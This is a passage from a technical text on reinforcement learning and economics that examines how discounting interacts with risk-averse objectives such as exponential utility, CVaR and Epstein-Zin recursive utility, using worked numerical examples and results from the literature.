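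A designer may therefore want a lower γ for learning than the one that represents the goal, but changing only γ changes the goal. If the machine owner of the first section has a γ of 0.9 but trains her agent at 0.4, it will run a worn machine at step 2 instead of servicing it. Pitis's formula avoids this because it gives rewards that preserve the true utilities at any γ. At step 2 those utilities are 10 for servicing and 7.6 for running, and the next state is worth 10 after servicing and 4 after running. At γ = 0.4 the owner should therefore set the rewards to 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 6 for servicing and 7.6 − 0.4 × 4 = 6 for running, in place of 1 and 4. The agent then services the machine because the next state is worth more. At γ = 0 the rewards would be 10 and 7.6, and the agent would not need to look ahead. The lower γ is, the more of the planning the owner has to do herself when she sets the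 rewards.

The discount factor can also describe the world. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, whose additive agent does not discount, recover the usual objective by letting the process end after each step with probability 1 − γ. The same method works for the cliff. With γ = 0.9, the model reproduces the variable discount factors if each step carries about a 44 per cent chance of a fatal fall on the high path and about a 3 per cent chance on the middle one. It then needs a fourth state for the fallen agent.

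Discounting rewards gives the same mean return as a matching chance that the process ends after each step, but a different distribution. A reward of 1 at every step, discounted at 0.9, has a return of exactly 10. If the process instead ends after each step with probability 0.1, the undiscounted total averages 10 with a standard deviation of about 9.5. This difference matters to a risk-averse agent but not to one that maximises the mean.

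## Risk attitudes applied to the whole return

A risk-averse objective must depend on more than the mean return. The most direct approach is to apply the risk attitude once, to the distribution of the whole return, which gives a static risk objective. Two common choices are exponential utility and conditional value at risk. Both are easy to interpret, but exponential utility conflicts with discounting, and conditional value at risk conflicts with planning by backward recursion.

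### Exponential utility of an undiscounted total

Exponential utility is u(x) = −e^(−λx), where λ > 0 is the coefficient of risk aversion. For an agent that maximises its mean, the certainty equivalent of a random total X is

−(1/λ) ln E[exp(−λX)],

the entropic certainty equivalent. For a coin flip between 0 and 2 with λ = 1, it is −ln(½ + ½e⁻²) ≈ 0.57, although the mean is 1. With λ = 0.1 it is 0.95. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, point out that for small λ it is close to the mean minus λ/2 times the variance. As λ grows, it falls towards the worst possible outcome.

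The same number also results if an opponent can change the coin's probabilities before the flip, but each change adds a penalty to the mean return. The penalty is 1/λ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities are from the old. The opponent minimizes the total by raising the probability of 0 from 0.5 to about 0.88. The mean is then 0.24 and the penalty 0.33, which add up to 0.57. So an agent with exponential utility behaves like a cautious agent that doesn't fully trust its probabilities.

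The useful property of exponential utility is that adding a sure amount c to a lottery raises the certainty equivalent by exactly c, because exp(−λ(c + X)) = exp(−λc) exp(−λX). Rewards that the agent has already collected multiply every option's expected utility by the same factor, so they can't affect its next choice. Ronald Howard and James Matheson used this in 1972, in the paper that gave risk-sensitive decision processes their name. Let M(s) be the smallest mean of exp(−λ × reward still to come) that the agent can achieve from state s. Then

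M(s) = min over a of e^(−λr(s, a)) × E[M(s′)],

with M = 1 when the process ends. This is a Bellman equation that multiplies where the usual one adds. In terms of the certainty equivalent V = −(1/λ) ln M, it becomes

V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) − (1/λ) ln E[exp(−λV(s′))] }.

In the three-step machine problem without discounting, with λ = 0.1, a sound machine at step 3 is worth 10 and a worn one 4. An even chance of the two is worth about 6.56, so a sound machine at step 2 is worth 16.56. A worn one at step 2 is worth 11 if the agent services it and 8 if it doesn't. An even chance of 16.56 and 11 is worth 13.40, so the whole problem is worth 23.40. The careful policy gives totals of 30, 24 and 21 with probabilities ¼, ¼ and ½. Applying the formula directly to that distribution also gives 23.40, compared with a mean of 24.

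When the process never ends, the undiscounted total usually grows without limit, so Howard and Matheson studied the long-run certainty equivalent per step. Even a temporary loss can affect this value. Suppose an agent loses 1 per step in a bad state, leaves that state for good with probability 0.1 at each step, and earns nothing afterwards. Its long-run average reward is zero. The probability of still being in the bad state after n steps is 0.9ⁿ, while exponential utility with λ = 1 weights the accumulated loss by eⁿ. Since 0.9e is greater than 1, the product of the two grows with n, and the certainty equivalent is about −0.89 per step. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz note that the best long-run rate can therefore depend on the starting state when the process eventually leaves some states for good.

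### Discounting and the delayed coin flip

With discounting, the return is r + γG′, where G′ is the return from the next step on, and

exp(−λ(r + γG′)) = exp(−λr) exp(−λγG′).

The agent now needs the mean of exp(−λγG′), which evaluates tomorrow's return at risk aversion λγ. The recursion has evaluated that return only at λ, which doesn't determine its value at λγ. At risk aversion 1, a coin flip between 0 and 2 is worth the same as a sure 0.566. At 0.9, the flip is worth 0.600, while the sure amount is still worth 0.566. Two continuations with equal value tomorrow can therefore differ in value today.

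Discounting shrinks a gamble t steps away by a factor of γᵗ, and the agent treats it like the full-sized gamble at risk aversion λγᵗ. The agent therefore tolerates distant risks more than near ones. Suppose γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, and the agent can choose between a sure 0.7 and the coin flip, with nothing else before or after.

| Delay in steps | Effective risk aversion | Value of the flip on delivery | Preferred |
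|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.57 | Sure 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.69 | Sure 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.72 | Coin flip |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.83 | Coin flip |

Delaying both options by five steps reverses the preference, so exponential utility of the discounted return violates stationarity for lotteries. If the agent still discounts every reward from its starting date once the five steps have passed, it keeps the lower risk aversion and takes the flip as planned. It is then time consistent, but its preferences aren't time invariant, because it accepts risks later that it would refuse now. If it instead applies λ = 1 afresh at every step, its preferences are time invariant, but it abandons the plan and takes the 0.7.

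### Stationarity leaves only the plain sum

One might hope that some other utility of the return would avoid the reversal. Suppose an agent ranks lotteries by E[f(G)], where f is smooth and increasing and each reward can take any value in some interval. Putting the same reward a in front of every stream turns a return of x into a + γx. Under stationarity, f(a + γx) and f(x) must rank all lotteries identically, so, as in Epstein's recursion, one is a straight-line function of the other:

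f(a + γx) = A(a) + B(a)f(x), with B(a) > 0.

Differentiating with respect to x once and then again gives

γf′(a + γx) = B(a)f′(x) and γ²f″(a + γx) = B(a)f″(x).

Divide the second equation by the first and write h for f″/f′. The result is

γh(a + γx) = h(x).

The right-hand side does not contain a, so h stays the same as a varies. Because the ranges of a + γx for different x overlap, h must be constant everywhere. The equation then becomes γh = h, so h is zero unless γ = 1.

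If h is zero, f is a straight line and the agent maximises the expected sum. If γ = 1, h may be any constant, and a negative h gives exponential utility with λ = −h. An agent that discounts, has stationary preferences and maximises expected utility must be risk-neutral in the return.

The argument requires the common first reward a to vary. If a is always zero, the equation becomes γh(γx) = h(x), and h(x) = −c/x also solves it. This is power utility, which has constant relative risk aversion. An agent with this utility doesn't change its preference when both options are only delayed, but it can when a reward comes first. With f(x) = √x, the coin flip is worth 0.5, so the agent prefers the sure 0.7 however long both are delayed. But if both options come one step after a reward of 10, the flip is worth about 0.98 and the agent prefers it, because it is barely averse to risks that are small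 relative to its total return.

### Traeger's argument against pure time preference

If an attitude to risk conflicts with discounting, we can also keep the attitude and give up discounting. Traeger (2012) argues for this in *Once Upon a Time Preference*. He considers an agent with a finite planning horizon that meets the expected-utility conditions at every date, is time consistent, and ranks sure streams by adding up utilities.

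Traeger defines risk aversion in terms of these utilities instead of amounts of consumption. In his example, a worker is indifferent between two contracts. One gives her a short holiday in each of two years, and the other gives her a long holiday in the first year and none in the second. A coin toss would instead give her either a long holiday followed by a short one, or a short holiday followed by none. Under additive utility, the toss has the same expected total utility as either contract. If she prefers the contracts to the toss, Traeger calls her intertemporally risk averse. This preference resembles correlation aversion, which he derives as a consequence.

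Traeger then adds two conditions separately. If the ranking of lotteries is stationary, the coefficient of this risk aversion must be the same number λ at every date, measured in the utility of that date. If the agent instead has timing indifference, and only its ranking of sure streams is stationary, the coefficient must shrink with the discount factor, as in the coin-flip table. An agent that meets both conditions needs λγᵗ = λ at every date, so either λ is zero or γ is 1. Traeger sees no convincing reason why a decision maker shouldn't have an attitude to risk, and he considers it irrational to pay for information that one can't use. He concludes that rationality rules out pure time preference, which means giving later utility less weight merely because it is later.

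His agent may still give the future less weight when it is more uncertain. With exponential utility and no discounting, an independent, normally distributed utility with mean m and variance v is worth m − λv/2. If the mean is 10, λ is 0.1 and the variance rises from zero by 1 per year, a utility received in ten years is worth 9.5 and one received in twenty is worth 9. Reducing the uncertainty raises these values, whereas the discount from a fixed γ would stay the same.

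The theorem does not determine what to give up. An economist who is more certain of γ than of λ could read it as an argument for risk neutrality. Over an infinite horizon, γ = 1 is hardly an option, because the sums diverge. Traeger also assumes period independence, meaning that the utilities of a sure stream add up across periods. This assumption is convenient, but rationality does not require it, and an agent can avoid the dilemma by dropping it.

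One example is the agent with exponential utility of an undiscounted total. As the previous section showed, its discount factor after a reward r is e^(−λr). If the process also ends after each step with probability 1 − δ, the factor becomes δe^(−λr). This agent maximises expected utility, has stationary preferences over lotteries, doesn't care when uncertainty resolves, and is averse to risk. Delaying the sure 0.7 and the coin flip by five steps without reward multiplies both utilities by δ⁵, so the agent still prefers the sure amount. A gain at step 3 matters less to it after a large reward at step 1, so no fixed γ reproduces its ranking of reward plans, and the functional equation doesn't apply. Up to the choice of zero and unit, the agent's utility function is that of Epstein and Hynes with k = δe^(−λr).

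### Policies that change with the date

An agent that combines γ < 1 with exponential utility of the return can still plan, but its policy has to change over time. Stratton Jaquette gave an example in 1976, which Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz work through with γ = ½ and λ = 1. Every two steps, the agent returns to the same state and chooses between two actions. The cautious action gives a reward of 1 immediately and has a 10 per cent chance of giving a further 8 at the next step. The bold action gives nothing immediately and has a 50 per cent chance of giving 8 at the next step. Discounted by one step, the 8 counts as 4, so the cautious action has a mean of 1.4 and the bold action a mean of 2.

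| Decision | Effective risk aversion | Cautious action | Bold action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 1 | 1.10 | 0.67 |
| Step 3 | 1/4 | 1.26 | 1.52 |
| Step 5 | 1/16 | 1.36 | 1.88 |

The values are certainty equivalents at the time of each decision. The best plan is to take the cautious action once and the bold action from then on, even though the state and the options never change. This plan has a value of about 1.64 from the start. An agent that treated every decision as its first would make the same plan each time, so it would always take the cautious action. That behaviour has a value of only 1.53 from the start.

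Jaquette proved that with finitely many states, some best policy eventually stops changing over time. This is plausible because λγᵗ tends to zero, so the agent comes close to maximising the mean. With infinitely many states, the policy may never stop changing. In 1992, Mokrane Bouakiz and Matthew Sobel found the same eventual settling in an inventory problem with exponential utility of the discounted cost. The best policy is to restock up to a target level, and over an infinite horizon the target changes for a while and then stays fixed.

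To compute such a policy, we can treat the current risk aversion as part of the state. Let W(s, λ) be the best certainty equivalent from state s at risk aversion λ. Then

W(s, λ) = max over a of { r(s, a) − (1/λ) ln E[exp(−λγW(s′, λγ))] }.

The value at each step depends on the value at the next step under a lower risk aversion, so the recursion works even though the values at a single λ don't determine one another. Kun-Jen Chung and Sobel developed this kind of dynamic programming in 1987, with a different exponential utility at each step.

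The changing policy is inconvenient for learning algorithms, which usually look for one rule that the agent can use at every date. *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (Thoppe, Prashanth and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a recursion that Evan Porteus proposed in 1975, which applies the exponential at each step. One of the paper's theorems equates the recursion's solution with the exponential utility of the discounted return, but the two objectives differ in general. Under the recursion, delay shrinks the values of the sure 0.7 and the coin flip in the same proportion, so the flip never becomes the preferred option.

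### What dynamic programming can optimise exactly

Howard and Matheson showed that exponential utility works in undiscounted problems. Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, asked which other objectives do. They imagine an ideal planner that works backwards from the end of a finite, undiscounted problem. In each state, it records the full distribution of the remaining reward and picks the action whose distribution scores best on the objective. They prove that the only continuous objectives for which this planner finds the best policy in every problem are the mean, exponential utility, and objectives that rank distributions the same way as one of these.

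The proof begins with two ways the planner can go wrong. Suppose the objective ranks distribution P above Q but ranks a mixture of P with some third distribution below the same mixture with Q. If the agent reaches the choice between P and Q only with some probability, and otherwise gets the third distribution, the planner still picks P, which makes the whole policy worse. So the objective must satisfy a weak form of expected-utility independence. Now suppose the objective ranks P above Q, but adding a constant c to the returns of both reverses the order. If the agent always collects c before reaching the choice, the planner again picks the wrong one.

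Independence and continuity together make the objective the mean of some utility f. To use the condition on constants, let φ(k) be the certainty equivalent of a coin flip between 0 and k. Adding x to everything must preserve the indifference, so

½f(x) + ½f(x + k) = f(x + φ(k)) for every x.

Differentiating twice with respect to k and setting k to zero gives f″(x) = 4φ″(0)f′(x), so f″/f′ is constant and f is linear or exponential. With discounting, the planner must also preserve rankings when each return x becomes c + γx. This requirement gives the same equation as stationarity, and only ranking by the mean return satisfies it.

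The planner fails even when it has entire distributions available, because it must commit to one action per state before the reward collected on the way there, or what else might have happened, can be taken into account. Marthe and colleagues conclude that distributional reinforcement learning, in which agents learn the distribution of the return instead of its mean, may make learning more stable but doesn't enlarge the set of objectives for which backward planning is exact.

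Evaluating a fixed policy is easier, since nothing has to be chosen. For example, one can calculate the variance of the return by computing its mean and mean square together, working backwards in time. One can approximate other properties of the distribution by representing each distribution with N points. Marthe and colleagues show that the error after H steps is then at most H²Δ/(2N), where Δ is the range of a single reward. In a test with 70 steps, rewards of 0 or 1, and 1,000 points, the total reward could be as high as 70. The bound was 2.45, and the actual error was about half of that.

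Continuity matters to the theorem. An agent that maximises its worst possible return can plan backwards with

V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ × the smallest possible V(s′) },

and this is exact with or without discounting. The objective is the limit of exponential utility as λ grows, and it isn't continuous, because an outcome with a probability of one in a billion counts fully and an impossible one doesn't count at all.

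### Conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average return over the worst fraction α of cases. The careful policy for the machine at γ = 0.9 has returns of 19.00, 22.24 and 27.10 with probabilities ½, ¼ and ¼. Its CVaR is 19.00 at α = ½ and 20.08 at α = ¾. At α = 1, CVaR is the mean, and as α approaches zero, it approaches the worst case. Bank regulators use CVaR to set capital requirements.

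If each return x becomes a + γx, a CVaR of c becomes a + γc. Delay therefore never reverses a preference, so CVaR avoids the conflict with stationarity that exponential utility has. But CVaR violates the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which can lead an agent to abandon its plan halfway through.

Suppose an agent maximises the CVaR of its undiscounted return over the worst three-quarters of cases. The process starts with a fair coin flip. On tails, the agent gets 0 and the process ends. On heads, it chooses between a sure 4 and a gamble that yields 2 or 10 with equal probability.

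Before the toss, the worst three-quarters of outcomes consist of tails, with probability ½, and the worse half of whatever happens after heads, with probability ¼. If the agent plans to take the sure 4, its CVaR is (½ × 0 + ¼ × 4)/¾ = 1.33. If it plans to gamble, its CVaR is (½ × 0 + ¼ × 2)/¾ = 0.67, so the best plan is to take the 4.

After heads, the agent applies its objective again. The worst three-quarters of the gamble now include some of the cases that pay 10, so the gamble's CVaR is (½ × 2 + ¼ × 10)/¾ = 4.67, which is more than 4. The agent therefore gambles, although before the toss it had judged gambling worse. Its choice changes because it now counts three-quarters of the heads branch. Before the toss, it counted only the worse half of that branch, because tails took up most of its worst cases. The reversal involves no delay in reward and no surprising information.

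### Carrying the accumulated reward

Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott showed in 2011 how to find the best CVaR plan by dynamic programming. Their method starts from another formula for CVaR:

CVaR of G = max over η of { η − (1/α)E[max(η − G, 0)] }.

Here η is a target, and max(η − G, 0) is the amount by which the return falls short of it. Once we fix η, the agent only has to minimise an expected shortfall. That is an expected-utility problem, so independence holds again, and an outer search finds the best target. For the example above, the expression in braces has these values:

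| Target η | Plan to take the 4 | Plan to gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 10 | −0.67 | 0.67 |

The best entry is at η = 4 with the sure amount. If the agent remembers this target after heads, it has no reason to switch to the gamble, because the sure 4 leaves no shortfall and the gamble leaves an expected shortfall of 1. The drawback is that the agent's later choices serve the objective it had at the start. An observer who saw only the choice after heads would not recognise the agent as one that maximises CVaR for the worst three-quarters of outcomes.

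The shortfall depends on the final return, so the agent also has to know how much it has collected. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz describe the general method for any utility u of the return. The state becomes (s, y, z), where y is the discounted reward so far and z is the discount factor that applies to the next reward. The value function satisfies

V(s, y, z) = max over a of E[V(s′, y + zr(s, a), γz)],

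and the agent starts with y = 0 and z = 1. No reward appears on the right-hand side, because y records it and u is applied to the total at the end. For an endless horizon, one can begin the iteration from the utility of getting the lowest possible reward forever or the highest possible reward forever. The results approach the true value from below and from above, so at every stage they bracket it.

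Skalse and Abate show that no Markov reward expresses a curved utility of the return at a fixed γ. Their result doesn't rule out this method, because this method adds the accumulated reward to the state.

The method also handles objectives that violate independence in other ways, provided that a search over one number turns them into expected utility. The variance penalty is an example, since

E[G] − c Var(G) = max over η of E[G − c(G − η)²].

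For each η, the right-hand side is the mean of a function of the return. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz treat CVaR, the entropic certainty equivalent and a version of the variance penalty as cases of what Aharon Ben-Tal and Marc Teboulle call the optimised certainty equivalent.

The table summarises what the best action may depend on, besides the state and the number of steps left.

| Objective | Undiscounted | Discounted |
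|---|---|---|
| Mean | Nothing more | Nothing more |
| Worst possible return | Nothing more | Nothing more |
| Exponential utility | Nothing more | The date |
| Other utility of the return | Reward so far | Reward so far and the date |
| CVaR | Distance to the target | Distance to the target |

For CVaR, the agent needs to track only one number besides the state, even with discounting. This number is w, the amount by which the agent is still short of its target, measured in units of the current step. After a reward r, the shortfall is (w − r)/γ in units of the next step.

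The extra number can add a lot of computation. With rewards of 0 or 1, twenty undiscounted steps allow only 21 different totals, but at γ = 0.9 every sequence has its own discounted total, so there are more than a million. In practice one has to round the totals to a grid. Marthe and colleagues say that algorithms of this kind need much more computation than ordinary dynamic programming.

### A popular shortcut that fails

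Researchers looked for a cheaper extra variable and found one in the risk level. In the coin example, the worst three-quarters of all cases contain the whole tails branch and half of the heads branch. So we can calculate the overall CVaR from the CVaR of each branch, using level 1 for tails and level ½ for heads. Georg Pflug and Alois Pichler proved a general rule of this kind. Let the next state be s with probability p(s). Then, for a fixed policy,

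CVaR at level α = min over ζ of the sum over s of ζ(s) × (CVaR from s at level αζ(s)/p(s)).

Each weight ζ(s) is the share of the worst cases that falls in its branch, so the weights add up to 1. In the example they are 2/3 for tails and 1/3 for heads, which gives 2/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 4 = 1.33 as before. The state needs only one extra number, between 0 and 1.

In 2015 Yinlam Chow and colleagues used the rule to search for the best policy. They let the agent choose the best action for each state and risk level, then took the minimum over ζ. Many later papers built on this method, including some on motion planning for automated vehicles. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) showed in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that the method can give the wrong answer, no matter how finely one divides the risk levels.

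Their counterexample has a single decision. The agent starts in one of two states with equal probability and maximises the CVaR of the worst half of cases. In state 2 it gets 10. In state 1 it can take a sure 0 or a gamble that gives −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. If it takes the 0, the worst half of cases is state 1 and the CVaR is 0. If it gambles, the worst half consists of the −50, with probability 0.2, and the 10, with probability 0.3, so the CVaR is (0.2 × (−50) + 0.3 × 10)/0.5 = −14. The best achievable value is therefore 0, but the decomposition gives 4.

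The error arises because Chow and colleagues' version lets the agent choose its action after seeing ζ, the weight on state 1. A real agent must choose first, and the rule then uses the ζ that is worst for that action. For the sure 0, the sum in the rule is 10 − 10ζ, with a minimum of 0 at ζ = 1. For the gamble, it is the larger of 10 − 60ζ and 90ζ − 50, with a minimum of −14 at ζ = 0.4. An agent that sees ζ first can take the sure 0 when ζ is below 0.6 and gamble when ζ is above 0.6, so the sum never falls below 4, but no actual policy can do this. Both actions give 4 at ζ = 0.6, so a policy read off from the calculation may well choose the gamble and get −14.

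Hau and colleagues suspect that the mistake went unnoticed because the rule is correct for evaluating a fixed policy. They also show that a similar decomposition for another measure, the entropic value at risk, fails even for a fixed policy. The method that carries the accumulated reward is unaffected because it maximises over targets, and the order of two maximisations doesn't matter. For the same reason, a risk-level decomposition works for value at risk, the threshold that the return falls below with probability at most α, because its rule takes the best split of the risk level between the states instead of the worst.

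## Risk attitudes applied step by step

An agent with a static risk objective usually has to keep track of the date or of the reward it has collected, because its objective concerns the whole return. Under a recursive risk objective, the agent applies its attitude to risk at every step, to the value of what follows, and needs to know only its current state. The general recursion is

V = W(r, CE(V′)).

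CE(V′) is the certainty equivalent of tomorrow's random value, and the aggregator W combines it with today's reward r. If CE is the mean and W is r + γCE(V′), this is the ordinary Bellman recursion. Jaśkiewicz and Nowak (2026), in *On the Bellman equation in recursive stochastic dynamic programming with the CES*, build other recursive objectives by changing CE and W. The agent can still plan backwards, and it keeps to its plans, because the value it assigns today to tomorrow's state is the value it will maximise when it gets there. But it is usually no longer indifferent to when uncertainty is resolved.

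### Lotteries that record when chance events happen

A ranking of lotteries over streams cannot express a preference for early or late news, so in 1978 David Kreps and Evan Porteus replaced these lotteries with temporal lotteries. Over two periods, a temporal lottery assigns probabilities to pairs, each consisting of an outcome for today and a lottery over outcomes for tomorrow. Suppose the agent gets c today for certain, and a fair coin decides whether tomorrow's outcome is drawn from lottery m or m′. If the coin is tossed today, the temporal lottery contains two equally likely pairs, (c, m) and (c, m′). If it is tossed tomorrow, the temporal lottery contains only the pair (c, ½m + ½m′). Every stream has the same probability in both cases, but the agent may still prefer one time for the toss to the other.

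Kreps and Porteus kept time consistency and assumed that the agent maximises expected utility at every date, but they did without timing indifference. Chew and Epstein (1989), in *The Structure of Preferences and Attitudes towards the Timing of the Resolution*, give the resulting formula, which in its simplest form is

U = Φ(c, E[U′]).

Here U is a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility, and Φ increases in its second argument. The value of an early toss is the average of Φ over the two results, while the value of a late toss is Φ at the average result. The agent therefore prefers the early toss if Φ is convex in its second argument, prefers the late toss if Φ is concave in it, and is indifferent if Φ is linear in it. In the linear case, the formula becomes the Uzawa-Epstein recursion. The general recursion has this form whenever the certainty equivalent comes from some utility f, because we can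 then take U = f(V).

Chew and Epstein also showed that time consistency and timing indifference together imply the core of expected-utility independence. Suppose the agent will find lotteries m and m′ equally good tomorrow, and let p be a third lottery. Today it compares two early tosses with the same odds, one leading to m or p and the other to m′ or p. By time consistency, these are equally good. By timing indifference, each is as good as the same toss held tomorrow, so the two later tosses are also equally good today. By time consistency again, the agent will find the mixture of m and p as good tomorrow as the mixture of m′ and p, as independence requires. An agent that violates independence, such as one that maximises CVaR, must therefore give up either time consistency or timing indifference.

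Chew and Epstein see nothing irrational in giving up timing indifference. They describe a doctoral student about to leave for a prepaid month in France while his exam results are waiting at the university. Some people would want to know the results before leaving, and others would rather not. If he were instead waiting to learn which of two equally attractive schools had offered him a job, fewer people would probably care about the timing. A condition that fits this intuition requires timing indifference only when the possible prizes are equally good. It permits some departures from expected utility, but a mixture of two equally good lotteries must still be exactly as good as each one.

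They also found a condition on timing that implies the Kreps and Porteus model. For every early toss, there must be a late toss that the agent finds equally good, though its odds may differ. If the change in odds depends only on the original odds and on how good the two prizes are, the agent maximises expected utility at every date.

### The risk-sensitive recursion

With the entropic certainty equivalent and ordinary discounting, the recursion is

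V = r − (γ/λ) ln E[exp(−λV′)].

Jaśkiewicz and Nowak credit Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent with the first use of this certainty equivalent at every step, in a control problem with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, though Porteus had proposed a similar recursion in 1975. For the three-step machine, with γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.1, the careful policy has a value of 21.27 under the recursion and 21.33 under exponential utility of the whole discounted return. The mean is 21.84. The recursion is more cautious because it applies the risk penalty to each gamble at full size and then discounts the result, whereas exponential utility discounts the gamble first.

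The order of these operations also creates a preference about timing. Take γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, and call the present step 0. A fair coin determines whether the agent gets a reward of 0 or 2 at step 2, and there are no other rewards.

| | Toss on the way to step 1 | Toss on the way to step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Value at step 1 | 0 or 1.8 | 0.510 |
| Its certainty equivalent at step 0 | 0.540 | 0.510 |
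| Value at step 0 | 0.486 | 0.459 |

After an early toss, the agent waits one more step for an amount it already knows, so the gamble it faces is between 0 and 1.8 instead of 0 and 2. The smaller gamble carries a smaller risk premium. The agent would pay about 0.03 now for the early toss, although it can do nothing with the result. In the notation of Kreps and Porteus, U = −exp(−λV) and

Φ(r, y) = −exp(−λr)(−y)^γ,

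where y is the expected utility of what follows, a negative number. This function is convex in y when γ < 1 and a straight line when γ = 1, so the preference for early news disappears without discounting. The recursion thus avoids the conflict between discounting and exponential utility. It keeps stationarity, discounting and aversion to risk, and gives up timing indifference.

The same recursion also describes an agent that is risk-neutral but does not fully trust its model. As with the single coin in the previous section, we can imagine an opponent that changes the probabilities at a cost. The opponent now acts at every step:

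V = r + γ × min over Q of { E_Q[V′] + (1/λ)D(Q, P) }.

P is the agent's model of the next step, Q is the opponent's replacement, and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between them. A large λ lowers the penalty for distorting P, so it represents an agent with little confidence in P. Other risk measures besides the exponential have similar interpretations. Acciaio and Penner (2009) explain in *Dynamic risk measures* that, under a mild continuity condition, every convex risk measure is the worst case, over a class of models, of the expected loss minus a penalty for each model.

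The two readings imply the same choices but suggest different ways of setting λ. A taste for caution gives no reason to change λ over time, but doubt about a model should fade as evidence for the model accumulates.

The opponent also explains the preference for an early toss. The prize of 2 has a present value of 1.62 whether the toss is early or late. But the opponent's penalty per unit of divergence, also in present value, is 0.9 for a toss on the way to step 1 and only 0.81 for a toss on the way to step 2. The smaller penalty lets the opponent distort the later toss more, so the agent values the later toss less. If the penalty were 1 in present value at every date, both tosses would be worth 0.513. The agent would then have exponential utility of the discounted return, so its effective risk aversion would fall with delay. Discounting the penalty keeps the agent's rule the same at every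 date, but it is hard to see why doubt about a model should make an agent want early news that it can't use.

### Epstein-Zin utility

Additive utility ties the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, written ψ here, to the inverse of relative risk aversion. Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin in 1989, and Philippe Weil in 1990, used the framework of Kreps and Porteus to separate them. In a version that Montrucchio and Stanca (2026), in *Uniqueness of Recursive Utility with Unbounded Consumption and Non-Expected Utility*, also use, an agent with positive consumption c has

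V = [(1 − γ)c^ρ + γ CE(V′)^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/ψ,

CE(V′) = (E[V′^(1−λ)])^(1/(1−λ)).

Here λ is relative risk aversion, so it measures the dislike of risks that are a given fraction of the value at stake. In the entropic certainty equivalent, λ instead measures the dislike of risks of a given absolute size. Sure streams carry no risk, so only γ and ψ affect how the agent ranks them. The factor 1 − γ only sets the unit of value, and the examples below omit it.

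Additive utility with ψ = 2 would force λ = ½, but an Epstein-Zin agent can combine ψ = 2 with λ = 2. Its recursion is then

√V = √c + γ√CE(V′),

and the certainty equivalent of an even chance is the harmonic mean of the two values. Suppose γ = 0.9, the agent consumes 1 at steps 0 and 1, and a coin decides whether it consumes 1 or 4 at step 2. If the toss comes on the way to step 2, the gamble is worth 1.6 and V at step 0 is 8.55. If the toss comes on the way to step 1, V at step 1 is either 3.61 or 7.84. The harmonic mean of these is 4.94, and V at step 0 is 9.01.

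V changes in proportion to consumption, so we can express this difference as a share of consumption. The agent would give up about 5 per cent of its consumption in every period to have the toss early. Economists call this share the timing premium. It is zero when λ = 1/ψ, the case of additive expected utility, and the agent prefers early resolution whenever λ is greater than 1/ψ. Epstein-Zin utility therefore cannot separate risk aversion from substitution without introducing a preference about when uncertainty is resolved. An economist who chooses λ and ψ to fit data on portfolios and saving also sets that preference.

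At ψ = 1 the aggregator becomes c^(1−γ) × CE(V′)^γ. Taking logarithms gives the risk-sensitive recursion, with (1 − γ) ln c as the reward and λ − 1 as the coefficient of risk aversion.

### The price of early news

In 2014 Larry Epstein, Emmanuel Farhi and Tomasz Strzalecki calculated the timing premium, the share of lifetime consumption that consumers would give up to have all risk resolved early, in a well-known model of asset prices, the long-run risk model of Ravi Bansal and Amir Yaron. According to Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026), in *Time consistency, temporal resolution indifference, and the separation of time and risk*, the premium was about 30 per cent, even though the consumers could not use the information to change their consumption.

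The figure follows from the model's parameters and does not measure anyone's preferences, but economists choose those parameters to explain why shares return so much more than safe assets. If nobody would pay 30 per cent for news with no practical use, the model explains share prices with preferences that people do not have. Its defenders would have to argue that people misjudge how bad it is for them to live with long-run uncertainty, or find different parameters that fit the prices equally well.

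Meissner and Pfeiffer (2022) tested the link between risk, substitution and timing more directly in an experiment. Kubler and colleagues report that roughly 40 per cent of the subjects were indifferent to timing. Meissner and Pfeiffer also measured each subject's attitudes to risk and to delay separately, and used the Epstein-Zin formula to predict a timing premium from them. The predicted premiums were negatively correlated with the measured ones. This suggests that a taste for early news, which may well exist, doesn't come from the gap between λ and 1/ψ.

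### Separation without a timing premium

Kubler and colleagues consider three properties that economists often want together: time consistency, timing indifference, and the freedom to choose attitudes to risk and to substitution separately. The standard models cannot satisfy all three over general temporal lotteries. Expected discounted utility ties the two attitudes together. Epstein-Zin utility separates them, but it is indifferent to timing only when λ = 1/ψ, which ties them together again.

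An older proposal, by Selden and Stux in 1978, gives up time consistency instead. The agent replaces each future period's consumption by its certainty equivalent as seen from today, then adds up the discounted utilities of these sure amounts. The result depends only on the odds for each period's consumption, so the date of a toss has no effect. In the example above, with the same γ, λ and ψ, the utility is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81√1.6 = 2.92 for both tosses. Its square is 8.55, the value that the Epstein-Zin agent assigns to the late toss.

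To see the inconsistency, suppose a fair coin is tossed before step 1, and tails gives consumption of 1 at step 1 and 4 at step 2. After heads, the agent can choose either the same pair or the reverse, 4 and then 1. Before the toss, planning to choose the same pair removes all risk from both periods, which then contribute 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 2 = 2.52. Planning to choose the reverse leaves an even chance of 1 or 4 in each period and contributes only (0.9 + 0.81)√1.6 = 2.16. The agent therefore plans to choose the same pair. After heads, however, the agent no longer considers the tails branch. Taking the 4 first is now worth 2 + 0.9 = 2.9, while keeping to the plan is worth 1 + 1.8 = 2.8, so the agent abandons the plan.

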